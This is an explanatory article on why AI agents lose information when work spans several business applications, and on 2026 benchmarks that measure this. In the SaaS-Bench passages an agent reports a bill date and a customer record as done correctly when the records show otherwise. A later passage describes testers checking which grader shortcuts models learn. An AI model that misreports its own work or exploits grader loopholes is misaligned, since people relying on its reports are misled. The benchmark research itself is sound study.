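# How AI agents lose track of work that spans several software applications

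## What must an agent keep track of when work spans several applications?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action. Companies increasingly give agents office work, which rarely involves only one program. A single request may require a customer database, a mailbox, a calendar and a spreadsheet. Many of these are SaaS ("software as a service") applications, which people use over the internet and which keep their own records. The agent has to take information from one application and use it in the next, and some of it is lost or becomes incorrect along the way.

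Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, describe a typical request from a user preparing a small event. The agent compares supplies in an online shop, fills a cart, updates a budget spreadsheet on a desktop computer, creates calendar entries on a phone, exports a short document and sends a message with the right details. Each step is easy, but it is hard to make the results agree, so that the budget matches the cart and the message matches the calendar. Agents still often fail at this kind of work in engineering. On the 1,301 tasks of *EngiWorld* (2026), across 26 professional applications, the strongest agents completed many tasks within one application but rarely carried a design across several.

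### The agent loop and the context window

*How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide for developers, divides the loop into five steps. The program around the model first sends it the user's request, standing instructions, and descriptions of the available tools. The model answers with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request for an action, such as listing the meetings in a calendar. The program carries out the action, which the model cannot do itself, and adds the result to the history. The model then receives the longer history and answers again. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting a tool, whether or not the records in the applications are correct, and that last text becomes the report to the user.

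The history matters because the model has no other record of the task. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same cycle in the Copilot tool, where the program calls the model once per pass and sends the full history each time. An agent may also write notes to a file, but it has to read them back into the history before they can affect what it does.

All of this has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text and images that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory". Instructions, tool descriptions, tool calls, results and the model's own output all count towards the limit. Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, have windows of one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while some older models have 200,000. When a long task approaches the limit, Anthropic's agent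 software applies compaction, which replaces the older history with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in compaction.

### Screens, APIs and connectors

A computer-use agent operates software by clicking and typing on a screen, as a person does. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives the model 17 actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and zooming in. To open a web browser, the model might request a left click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down, followed by a screenshot. A program performs both actions on a separate machine and returns the screenshot to the model. Google describes a similar cycle for its own model.

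The alternative is an API, an interface through which a program reads or changes an application's records directly. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) gives agents two tools for using APIs. One searches the technical descriptions of about 500 API functions in 47 simulated applications and returns up to five matches. The other sends a request to the function the agent picks. The reply is structured text, with fields such as a meeting's number and start time. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes such connections. A small program called a server offers one application's functions as tools, which any agent software that follows the standard can use.

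*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can use the screen to operate old or closed software whose API is missing or incomplete, but the effect of a click then depends on window layout, timing and which field is active. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) adds that screenshots fill up the context and that coordinates become wrong when the layout changes. Calls to text-based tools use fewer resources and are less prone to error, but many applications offer no such tools, and an agent that relies on them does not see the result on screen.

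For a capable model, whether it works through a screen or an API may make little difference to the score. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) compared the same model on the same tasks using each method. The two scores were within four points of each other on a 100-point scale, and the screen did better in two of the four sets of tasks. Some agents combine the two methods. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) cites CoAct-1, in which a coordinating component gives some subtasks to a "Programmer" and others to a screen operator.

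### What joins the applications

Each application has its own state (the records and settings it holds at a given moment), identifiers, vocabulary and permissions. Renaming a meeting in the video-call service Zoom changes nothing in Google Calendar unless someone has linked the two. One of the Zoom meetings in AutomationBench has the number 1234567890, and the calendar event that clashes with it has the label evt_conflict_001. A meeting's title is its "topic" in Zoom and its "summary" in Google Calendar. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 23 real business applications, each with its own login and database.

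Connectors preserve this separation. Under the Model Context Protocol, the software that runs the agent opens a separate client for each server. Servers are not allowed to read the whole conversation or "see into" one another, and the full history stays with the agent's software. This protects confidential data, but it also means that a calendar connector cannot compare a date with the email it came from. The model or the agent's software has to make that comparison.

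The 28 July release of the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026) removed the protocol's own sessions, which moved still more of the work of keeping track into the agent's context. A server that needs continuity between calls can now issue a handle, a short reference that the model passes back with its next request. Although this gives the agent one more identifier to copy correctly, the developers found that it worked better than keeping the information hidden in the connection, because the model can see the handle and pass it between tools.

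Where no direct link exists, then, only the agent's context joins the applications. The point in a task where information from one application comes into use in another is an application boundary, and what the agent must carry over it is the cross-application context. A reimbursement task from SaaS-Bench has examples of all its parts. The agent must approve an expense claim in a personnel system, enter a vendor, a bill and a payment in the accounting program BigCapital, and log the finished work in Twenty, a customer database. It has to carry:

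- the goal: a claim that ends up approved, paid and logged;
- the rules: the bill must bear the date 20 March 2026;
- identifiers: the email address that marks the right vendor;
- values read: 8,500 for travel, 1,500 for food and 350 for calls;
- changes made: the vendor now exists, so the agent should not create a second one;
- work remaining: after the payment, the entry in Twenty is still missing.

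Some of these parts are easier to recover than others. An agent that has lost an amount can look it up again in the personnel system. But no application lists the remaining work, so an agent that has lost track of it must compare the original request with the records in all three applications.

### A scheduling conflict, step by step

In one AutomationBench task, a short request involves a Zoom meeting and a Google Calendar event that clash at 2:00 p.m. on 20 February 2026. The agent must check a priority policy in a spreadsheet to see which one wins, add a prefix to the losing meeting's title to mark it as rescheduled, and post a summary in a Slack channel. The summary must name the winner and the loser and include both identifiers.

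Zoom has four meetings, two of them at 14:00. One of those two already has the prefix, which leaves the "Q1 Product Review", with two external registrants. The calendar has three events. The one at 14:00 is the "Executive Strategy Session", which the chief technology officer will attend. A decoy event has "2:00 PM PST" in its description but starts at 19:00.

Under the spreadsheet's four ranked rules, a meeting with a top executive comes first, followed by one marked as a priority, one with external guests, and an ordinary internal meeting. The calendar event therefore ranks higher. In an email, an outside partner calls the product review "critical" and asks for the opposite result, but the policy allows only internal leadership to change the rules.

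The table follows one workable order of steps.

| Application | What the agent reads | What it writes | What must survive the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Calendar | The events of 20 February | Nothing | The event's ID and title; the executive's attendance |
| Zoom | Four meetings | Nothing yet | The meeting's ID and exact title; its external guests |
| Google Sheets | The ranked rules and who may change them | Nothing | The ranking; the bar on outside requests |
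| Gmail | The partner's email | Nothing | The decision that the calendar event wins |
| Zoom, again | The meeting to rename | The new title | Both IDs; which meeting won; the completed change |
| Slack | The list of channels | The summary, in #ops-updates only | Nothing further |

No single application in this task contains enough information to settle the conflict. The calendar shows the executive's attendance, the spreadsheet contains the rule that makes it decisive, and the resulting change has to be made in Zoom. The agent must keep track of the calendar event's ID for even longer. Neither the decision nor the renaming requires the ID, so an agent that works in this order reads it at the start and needs it only in the last message.

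Shepard and Salimans judge the run by the records it leaves. The Zoom meeting must have its new title, and the Slack message must contain the event's title and both IDs. They forbid six outcomes, including a renamed calendar event, a second prefix on the meeting that already had one, and any message in the general channel. One wrong record fails the whole task. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model in their tests of April 2026, completed 9.9 percent of the benchmark's tasks.

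### Never found, lost, or written wrongly

If the Slack summary arrives without the calendar event's ID, the agent may never have retrieved the event's full record. It may instead have read the ID but lost it or stopped using it before writing the message. Or it may still have had the ID but put it in the wrong place or used the event's title instead. The records in Slack look the same in all three cases, so only the log of the run can show which one occurred. The cause matters for repair because better search won't help an agent that has already found the ID, nor will a longer memory help one that fills in a form incorrectly.

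Shepard and Salimans often saw agents fail to find data. An agent would assume, for instance, that records were in a customer database when they were in a spreadsheet, and give up after a few general searches. When the testers gave hints about which API functions to call, but not the values to enter, even small models such as Claude Haiku scored around 80 to 100 percent. This suggests that finding the right place to look is a large part of the difficulty, although the hints also gave clues about how to fill in each request.

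In the reimbursement task, Claude Opus 4.6 noted at step 124 of 210 that its bill in BigCapital was dated 19 March instead of 20 March, and opened the form to correct it. At step 165, its notes listed the bill as created and paid, with no mention of the date. Shi and colleagues found that the final report gave the date as 20 March, while the record still had 19 March. The agent still had the correct date when it wrote the report, but had lost track of the unfinished correction.

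In another SaaS-Bench task, the same model had the right information but entered it incorrectly. It had to create a company customer called Arcturus Digital in BigCapital, and the task also mentioned a contact person, Elena Vasquez. The agent entered both names in the form. BigCapital treats such an entry as an individual, so the new customer was Elena Vasquez, with the company name only a detail in her record. The agent wrote in its notes that it had successfully created "Arcturus Digital", and it attached two invoices and a payment to the wrong kind of customer.

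The grader's search for Arcturus Digital then returned "not found", as it would have if the agent had never opened BigCapital. Shi and colleagues report that most failed checks across the benchmark concerned missing records, and they conclude that agents often fail to reach or attempt the required step. But some of the records counted as missing may exist under another name or type, as this one did.

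### Tests before 2025

The tests available in 2023 and 2024 could reveal only some of these failures. Mind2Web (2023) used stored snapshots of 137 websites. WebArena (2023) ran four working websites and checked the final state, but its tasks involved only limited movement between applications. In 2024, OSWorld put agents on a real operating system with web and desktop programs, AppWorld offered nine simulated applications through APIs, and TheAgentCompany added professional tasks across several applications. According to Shepard and Salimans, neither OSWorld nor AppWorld required agents to consult company policies. Shi and colleagues found that tasks in OSWorld and TheAgentCompany did not average more than 100 steps. Later tasks are longer. Shen and colleagues report that people need 15 steps for OSWorld's reference tasks and about 68 for OS-Omni's. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 68.5 percent on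 OS-Omni in November 2026.

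## How are agents tested on such work, and how well do they do now?

Researchers test an agent on this kind of work by giving it a set of applications with known records, making one request, and inspecting the records when the agent stops. This is called end-state grading, and the agent's own report doesn't affect the score. Most 2026 benchmarks divide the desired result into checkpoints, which are pass-or-fail conditions such as whether a bill has the right date. Researchers then calculate two scores from the same runs. Strict completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the share of all checkpoints passed, including those in unfinished tasks.

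Agents improved quickly in 2026. The best strict score on AutomationBench rose from 9.9 percent in April to 56.3 percent in November. Partial scores are usually far higher than strict ones, so comparing one with the other can be very misleading.

### SaaS-Bench: real applications in a browser

Shi and colleagues built SaaS-Bench from 23 open-source applications that companies can install and use. The applications cover six fields, including finance, healthcare administration and media production. A newly installed accounting system is empty, so the team filled the databases with data from public datasets and records that language models generated to fit each application. They reset the software to the same starting state before every run, so an agent's mistakes in one run cannot affect the next.

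Of the 106 tasks, 99 involve at least two applications, and half involve exactly three. Shi and colleagues started from an occupation, such as finance operator or supply-chain coordinator, and had Claude Opus 4.6 draft a scenario with reference steps and an expected result. Human experts revised or rejected drafts with ambiguous wording or unverifiable results. They also looked for tasks that used several applications without connecting the work in them, such as parallel jobs that didn't depend on each other. Finally, the experts carried out each task and compared the outcome with the grading program.

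The agent receives the request, the web addresses of the applications and its logins. It sees each page as a screenshot and as structured text, and it can click, type, scroll and keep notes in files. It cannot run scripts, query a database or use an API. The agent must therefore read, retain and type in a customer's email address to move it from one application to the next.

Each checkpoint has a weight. The grading program checks some by looking up a database record or a file, and others by comparing text against fixed rules. A language model grades what fixed rules can't assess, such as the quality of a report. In the reimbursement task, Claude Opus 4.6 earned 16 of 20 points. The bill with the wrong date lowered the partial score by only two points, but it was enough to fail the task under strict completion.

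In the May 2026 results, none of the 14 models finished more than four of the 106 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each finished four, a strict completion rate of 3.8 percent. Opus 4.7 also had the highest partial score, 43.9 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 at 43.8 percent. But GPT-5.5 finished only two tasks, fewer than the older GPT-5.4, whose partial score was 37.0 percent. All the agents clearly did badly, but the totals are so small that one or two tasks decide the ranking, so it is unclear which agent was best.

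Among the failed checkpoints, missing records outnumbered wrong values. Results also varied by field. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.9 percent in software projects, but only 31.8 percent in business and finance and 29.7 percent in healthcare administration, where agents had to handle more structured records, numerical limits and specialized procedures.

These figures describe the agents of May 2026 and are probably out of date, but there appear to be no published SaaS-Bench results for newer models. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, offers evidence that agents have since improved. In its December test, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98 percent on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The best models can evidently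 operate a browser well. But those three programs belong to one office suite, and the test does not show how well the models would carry an expense claim through three separate databases.

### AutomationBench: simulated applications and APIs

Shepard and Salimans built AutomationBench at Zapier, a company that sells software for linking business applications. The benchmark simulates 47 applications. A program stores each application's records and answers the agent's requests in the format of the real API, including results split over several pages, required fields and common error messages. The agent gets only a single instruction and its search and request tools. It cannot ask questions and may take up to 50 steps, a limit that agents rarely reached in April.

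The tasks come from six departments: sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. Shepard and Salimans took patterns of work from customers' negative feedback on Zapier's agents, without using the customers' data. Language models helped turn these patterns into tasks. Shepard and Salimans published 600 tasks and kept more than 600 others private. The official scores come from the private set, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers.

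Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* explains the grading with a task about a sale. The agent must mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. It has to combine information from several places:

- The customer database has deals with Meridian Corp, Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation. The right one is worth €120,000.
- One spreadsheet has two exchange rates, 1.10 from 10 January and 1.30 from 25 January. The newer rate gives $156,000.
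- Another spreadsheet lists the customer as "Mid-Market" in December and "Enterprise" in January.
- An email contains the routing policy. News of an Enterprise deal goes to the executive team, and also to the escalation team if the customer has an urgent support case open. There is such a case, but it is on the account of Meridian's parent company.

Six assertions about the final records decide the result. Three require that the right deal is marked as won, that the executive team was emailed the correct name, amount and tier, and that the escalation team was emailed the same details. The other three require that no notice went to the vice president of sales, the small-business team or the general sales address. Without these last three, an agent could pass by writing to everyone. They also help diagnose failures. A notice to the vice president suggests that the agent used the outdated tier,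 while one to the small-business team suggests that it chose the wrong customer with a similar name.

The official score is strict completion. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 9.9 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6 percent. By late November, the best score on Zapier's leaderboard was 56.3 percent. The leader appears to have been Google's Gemini 4 Neon, because no other model's scores in the six departments were high enough to produce that total. The leader's cost per task hardly changed, from $1.80 in April to $1.69 in November.

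Some of the rise may come from repairs to the benchmark. Shepard and Salimans planned to keep fixing faulty tasks, and the November leaderboard is version 1.0.6. But the rise is probably too large for repairs to explain most of it.

Results in November still differed widely by department. Gemini 4 Neon completed 68 percent of the marketing tasks and 68 percent of the operations tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score in support, at 46 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score in human resources, at 43.3 percent.

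A score can also reflect the work of more than one model. Zapier lists 31.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, but in 260 of the 657 tasks a safety filter blocked some of that model's steps and Claude Opus 5 took them over. Zapier leaves this pairing out of its comparison by department.

### Strict scores, partial scores and forbidden effects

Shi and colleagues explain the gap between strict and partial scores with a short calculation. If an agent passes each checkpoint with probability p, and the checkpoints are independent, it passes all N of them with probability p^N. At 95 percent per checkpoint, an agent would finish a task with 12 checkpoints about 54 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it would finish about 89 percent of the time, so small gains in reliability per checkpoint bring large gains in completion.

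Real checkpoints are not independent, however. The formula predicts that an agent passing 44 percent of checkpoints would finish a 15-checkpoint task about once in 200,000 attempts, but Claude Opus 4.7, with a partial score of 43.9 percent, finished four of 106 tasks. Some tasks are easier than others, and one mistake can make an agent fail many checkpoints in the same task.

A partial score is a poor guide to how many mistakes an agent made or how long a person would need to correct them. In the Arcturus Digital task, for example, the customer record was worth one point out of 33, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost ten points by creating the wrong kind of customer. The grader could not match the invoices, the payment or the balance to the company as a result.

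Neither score distinguishes between work the agent failed to finish and harm it caused. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) introduced a version of AutomationBench that does. It uses 657 of Zapier's private tasks in 40 applications, with nearly 12,000 assertions, about 18 per task. Some assertions are objectives that the agent must achieve. The rest are guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. For example, sending a message to the wrong team violates a guardrail.

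Separating objectives from guardrails matters because a plain count of passed assertions can give credit to an agent that does nothing. In the Meridian task, three of the six conditions hold before the agent acts. Artificial Analysis counts only objectives as progress, and its main score is the share of objectives completed without violating any guardrail.

Suppose one agent completes every objective for Meridian but also notifies the vice president of sales, which breaks a guardrail. It gets no credit in the main score. A second agent forgets the escalation team but breaks no guardrail, so it keeps two thirds of the credit, although both agents fail under strict completion.

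In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with a main score of 48.6 percent and completed 73 percent of objectives. The older Claude Opus 4.8 took over in about 18 percent of Fable 5's tasks. By late November, Gemini 4 Neon had the best main score on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, 79.3 percent, and completed about 94 percent of objectives. Guardrail violations therefore reduced its score by about a sixth. Zapier's best strict score that month was lower still, at 56.3 percent.

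The 94 percent gives some idea of how much of the work is already done when an employee reviews and completes every task. If nobody checks the agent's work, the strict score is the relevant one, because close to half of the tasks would leave at least one wrong or missing record.

The number of violations means little by itself. In the July results, it ranged from 0.46 per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.26 for Qwen3.7 Plus. In November, an older and much smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, had among the fewest violations (0.00 per task), probably because it changed very little in the applications. Artificial Analysis therefore also divides completed objectives by violations. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best ratio in July, at 15 objectives per violation.

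The hardest departments for agents may have changed too. In July, agents completed an average of about a third of the objectives in finance and about 60 percent in support and operations. On Zapier's November leaderboard, the best model completed 65 percent of finance tasks, while the best result in support was 46 percent. The July figures average all models and include partial credit, while the November figures cover only the top results under strict grading, so these differences may explain part of the reversal.

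Recent models also show a wide gap between partial and strict scores in programming. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gave agents 101 software assignments with requirements scattered among 26 simulated colleagues and various workplace records. The two leading models passed about 63 percent of the tests for the new code but completed fewer than 8 percent of the assignments. When given all the requirements at the start, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving raised their test pass rates by about 16 percentage points but completed no more assignments.

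### Long tasks and whole workdays

AutomationBench tasks are fairly short. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 much longer tasks. The agent operates a full desktop computer and has 31 imitation web services to work with, such as a mailbox, a bank and a team chat. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and about 65 percent require two or more applications or services.

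One task is again an expense claim. The agent must follow a guide in a PDF file, find receipts in a mailbox, match them to bank charges and get employee details from an earlier report. A new email may arrive during the work and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is played by another language model.

In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest strict completion rate, 20.6 percent, and a partial score of 54.8 percent. It cost about $72 per task, compared with about $25 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 came within about five points of Opus's partial score but completed only 13.0 percent of the tasks.

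In August, *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported much higher figures: 73 percent for Simular's agent Sai, 70.57 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 62.57 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cross treats the 73 percent as the share of tasks completed but does not specify the metric.

At least the two more precise figures, 70.57 and 62.57 percent, are probably partial scores. A strict score from a single run would correspond to a whole number of finished tasks out of 108 or fewer, and neither figure does, though an average over several runs could also produce them. If they are partial scores, the right comparison is with June's 54.8 percent, and the improvement is much smaller than a jump from 20.6 percent would suggest.

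Two scores on the same 108 tasks may also come from different tools and different judges. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that combines screen control with typed system commands, whereas most of the official runs relied on the screen. Its evaluation used Qwen3.7-Plus to judge open-ended results and simulate the user, while XLANG Lab had used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The most recent of these benchmarks, *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), extends the test to a nine-hour workday. It simulates 56 companies, each with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 colleagues. The agent handles routine duties while running a project that involves several departments. Only the colleagues can complete the project's subtasks, and new events arrive during the day. A workday counts as solved only if the agent meets every required responsibility and takes no prohibited action.

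In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6 percent) under this strict rule. Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4 percent, and 13 of the 18 models solved less than 20 percent, so a buyer cannot assume that a model somewhat behind the leaders will do almost as well. Rankings also differ between benchmarks. When Zapier tested Claude Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, the model led in none of the six departments.

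The table gives the best results by date. A dash means that the figure is not available.

| Benchmark | Date of result | Best model | Strict completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.9% | – |
| SaaS-Bench | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.8% (equal with GPT-5.4) | 43.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| AutomationBench-AA | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, partly replaced by Opus 4.8 | – | 73% of objectives; 48.6% after violations |
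| AutomationBench | November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 56.3% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | – | 94% of objectives; 79.3% after violations |
| ORGWorld | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.6% | – |

Only rows for the same benchmark show progress over time. Each benchmark has its own tasks and conditions for success, so the 69.6 percent on ORGWorld does not mean that a full workday is easier than an AutomationBench task.

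### Limits of the benchmarks

A low score partly reflects how the makers selected the tasks. Shepard and Salimans experimented to learn what was difficult for current models, then made easy tasks harder by adding irrelevant records, similar names and rules that override one another. The 9.9 percent score from April is therefore not an estimate of how much ordinary office work an agent could do. On a separate set of simple workflows with explicit instructions, even the small model Claude Haiku scored 97 percent.

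The same selection may exaggerate later progress, because traps that suit the weaknesses of early 2026 models could be less effective against models with other weaknesses. Some evidence suggests that the weaknesses were particular to each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 71 percent of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 solved in April, although their total scores were almost equal. But the leading models also improved greatly on the partial measure, and outdated traps seem unlikely to account for most of the change.

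Tasks written with the help of language models may also be unrealistic. XLANG Lab tried this method for *OSWORLD 2.0* and found that the proposed tasks often had implausible materials, strung unrelated operations together, or left loopholes in the grading. Trained annotators produced about 90 percent of the final tasks. Shepard and Salimans acknowledge that some of their tasks may be unrealistic or impossible, and that they could inspect only samples by hand.

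Their main reply is the test with hints, in which even small models solved most tasks. This is good evidence that most of the tasks can be solved, but weaker evidence that the accepted solution is the only reasonable one, because the hints came from people who already knew what the grader would accept. A careful employee without hints might read some of the requests differently.

The simulated applications in AutomationBench require no login and reproduce only part of each API, so an agent that does well there may still have trouble with permissions in a real company. However, simulation lets every agent start from identical records, and mistakes harm nobody. SaaS-Bench is closer to real work because it runs complete applications, although much of their data is artificial.

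Graders can also make mistakes, and a task may be broken. In the SaaS-Bench reimbursement task, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 failed two checkpoints, but Shi and colleagues attribute only one of these failures to an error by the agent. If, as a hypothetical, 10 percent of the failure verdicts on AutomationBench were wrong, the best score in November would be about 61 percent instead of 56. The correction would be larger for benchmarks on which most runs fail.

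AutomationBench is especially strict about wording. Its grader looks for exact text, so an agent that paraphrases a required value in a message fails, even if a colleague would have understood it. Shepard and Salimans regard such paraphrasing as a failure to follow instructions, and they prefer fixed rules because a language model judge might favor some models over others. For *OSWORLD 2.0*, XLANG Lab allowed some variation in format and let language models decide about 12 percent of the total score, after checking each judge against labeled examples.

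Graders can also pass incorrect work. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route would pass. XLANG Lab searched for such loopholes by hand and with coding agents. Shepard and Salimans trained models on their own benchmark to see which shortcuts the models would learn. Both teams then tightened their graders.

The scores are harder to judge because neither Shi and colleagues nor Shepard and Salimans report how often a skilled employee completes their tasks under the same grader. The best agents of November would be far behind people who scored 95 percent on AutomationBench, but close to people who scored 60 percent because they too overlooked an email or reworded a message. XLANG Lab measured how long its tasks take people and had two annotators complete each one, so they are at least known to be feasible.

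Zapier has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells automation, its leaderboard invites readers to try the models in its own product, and models usually scored somewhat higher with Zapier's tools than with the plain APIs. Others can check the published tasks and code for bias. Artificial Analysis, in partnership with Zapier, also runs the private tasks itself, which provides an independent check on the scores. But Zapier still chooses the tasks, its assertions determine what counts as correct, and outsiders cannot inspect the private set.

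## Do tasks fail because they span more applications, or because they are longer?

Tasks that span several applications usually take more steps as well, so a low score on them has at least two possible explanations. The agent may lose information when it moves between applications, or it may fail more often because it has more to do. A better way of passing records between applications would do little for an agent that fails just as often on equally long work in one program. Most published scores can't be used to tell these explanations apart, but a few studies come close to separating them.

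### WindowsWorld

*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 181 tasks in 17 Windows desktop applications, including Excel, Chrome and the mail program Thunderbird. About 78 percent of the tasks involve two or more applications. A language model drafted the tasks for 16 occupations, and four human reviewers rejected those with unclear instructions or subjective criteria.

Tasks have five intermediate checkpoints on average. Qwen3-VL-Plus, a model that can read images, judges both the checkpoints and the final result from the log of the run. On 100 tasks, its judgments agreed closely with those of two human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, maximum 1) of 0.87 for checkpoints and 0.83 for final results. Most of its mistakes came from windows that hid the relevant part of the screen.

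The best system was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which received screenshots and a text description of the elements on screen. It completed 37 of the 181 tasks, or 20.4 percent.

| Level | Tasks | Fewest steps for an expert (average) | Checkpoints passed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One application | 39 | 9.7 | 67.5% | 14 (35.9%) |
| Several applications, fixed sequence | 80 | 18.1 | 49.2% | 14 (17.5%) |
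| Several applications, with decisions along the way | 50 | 27.8 | 38.6% | 7 (14.0%) |
| Impossible tasks, which the agent should report as such | 12 | – | – | 2 (16.7%) |

The completion rate halved when tasks went from one application to several. Adding decisions and about ten more steps lowered it by only another 3.5 points, a difference that could easily be chance with so few tasks. This is weak evidence against length as the main cause, because moving from one application to several also nearly doubled the length of the work, and the share of checkpoints passed fell more evenly, by 18 points and then 11.

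The levels are only a rough guide to the number of applications. Forty tasks use one application, 43 use two, 86 use three and 12 use four or five, but Li and colleagues don't give completion rates for these groups. One of their examples of a single-application task has the agent copy text from Chrome into Notepad. They also report that Agent S3 with GPT-5, which was not part of their own test, succeeded on 87.2 percent of tasks with one application and 58.7 percent with several, but they don't adjust these rates for task length.

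Some of the other results provide little evidence about coordination. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working from screenshots alone, completed no tasks at any level. Li and colleagues attribute this to trouble locating items on the screen, and an agent that can't click the right button will fail even when a task uses only one application.

All the general-purpose models in this test date from late 2025, and newer ones have largely overcome that weakness. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 305 Linux tasks in September 2026. Claude Opus 4.8's clicks advanced the current subgoal 92.5 percent of the time. The model completed 83.5 percent of the 109 tasks that required at least four applications, so the 20 percent from WindowsWorld is out of date as a measure of what agents can do.

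Opus 4.8 did better on those tasks than on a group chosen for its uncommon applications, where it completed 78.6 percent. Claude Opus 5 did worse on those tasks, completing 70.6 percent, compared with 81.2 percent in the uncommon-application group. The two groups differ in more than the number of applications, so neither result isolates the effect of that number. The grading was also more lenient than end-state grading, because a subgoal counted as completed if the agent had achieved it at any point, even if a later action undid it. Still, these figures give little support to the idea that four applications are in themselves too many for a strong agent.

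### Three measures that rise together

Shi and colleagues compared scores on SaaS-Bench with three measures of complexity. The average score fell from 65 percent on tasks with at most six checkpoints to 27 percent on tasks with 18 or more. It also fell from about 53 percent on the simplest tasks to under 20 percent on those with the longest runs. The score declined with the number of applications too, but the decline was steady only up to three applications.

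Shi and colleagues point out that the three measures are correlated. Tasks with more applications tend to have longer runs and more checkpoints, so any one of the three could cause the decline seen with all three. Statistical adjustment would probably not help much, since there are only 106 tasks and half of them use exactly three applications.

Shi and colleagues measured task length by the number of steps Claude Opus 4.6 took, but a struggling agent takes more steps. A long run may therefore be a symptom of failure as well as a cause. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 324 steps per task and scored 23.3 percent, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 175 and scored 43.9 percent. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in programming, where a standard agent succeeded in 39 of 46 shorter runs but only 34 of 98 longer ones.

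Estimates based on human work avoid this problem and also show a decline in success. In *APPSim-Bench* (2026), a test with phone applications, GPT-5 succeeded in 43.6 percent of tasks that need up to five steps, 31.4 percent of those that need six to ten, and 14.1 percent of longer ones. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed a task that takes more than 163 minutes. Longer tasks are clearly harder, but they may also involve more applications, and neither source holds the number of applications constant.

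Each extra application also adds an interface, and some interfaces are much harder for agents than others. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues found that all three leading models in their test did better than people on Linux, but the best results on Apple's macOS and iOS were 25.6 and 33.5 percentage points below human performance. Adding a phone to a Linux desktop task could therefore make it harder even if the agent transferred every value correctly.

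### Later checkpoints fail more often

If length matters, an agent should become less reliable as a task goes on. Shi and colleagues divided each task's checkpoints into early, middle and late ones, and every model they examined passed fewer of the late ones. Stronger models passed more of the early checkpoints but declined by a similar proportion. Shi and colleagues conclude that current agents have a structural weakness in preserving context and intermediate results over long tasks.

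This is plausible, but there are simpler reasons for such a decline. Late checkpoints often depend on earlier ones. In the Arcturus Digital task, for example, the agent also lost the points for its invoices and payment because the customer record was the wrong kind. An agent that gives up early will miss mainly late checkpoints, and Shi and colleagues believe Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did so. Late checkpoints may also involve the second or third application in the workflow, which again makes it hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of using more applications.

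The WindowsWorld results allow a slightly better test, because Li and colleagues recorded which checkpoint each run failed first. Working from screenshots alone on tasks with several applications, Gemini 3 Flash failed the first checkpoint in 23 percent of runs. Of the runs that passed it, 34 percent failed the second, and of those that passed both, 42 percent failed the third. Earlier failures can't explain this rise, because each percentage counts only runs that had passed every earlier checkpoint.

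However, the pattern was not consistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the corresponding figures were 39, 37 and 52 percent. Gemini 3 Flash inside the Agent S3 framework had its lowest risk at the third checkpoint. Later steps may also simply be harder than the first, which is often opening a file or finding a web page.

### Does the risk compound with length?

The strongest argument for length is Shi and colleagues' formula for the chance of completing a task, p^N, where p is the pass rate per checkpoint and N is the number of checkpoints. Even if p stays the same, the chance shrinks as N grows. Shi and colleagues call near-zero completion "a mathematical inevitability" at the pass rates of real agents. If this is right, extra applications would matter only if they lowered p or added checkpoints.

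On SaaS-Bench, however, agents complete far more tasks than the formula predicts, and other benchmarks with closely connected work show the same kind of discrepancy.

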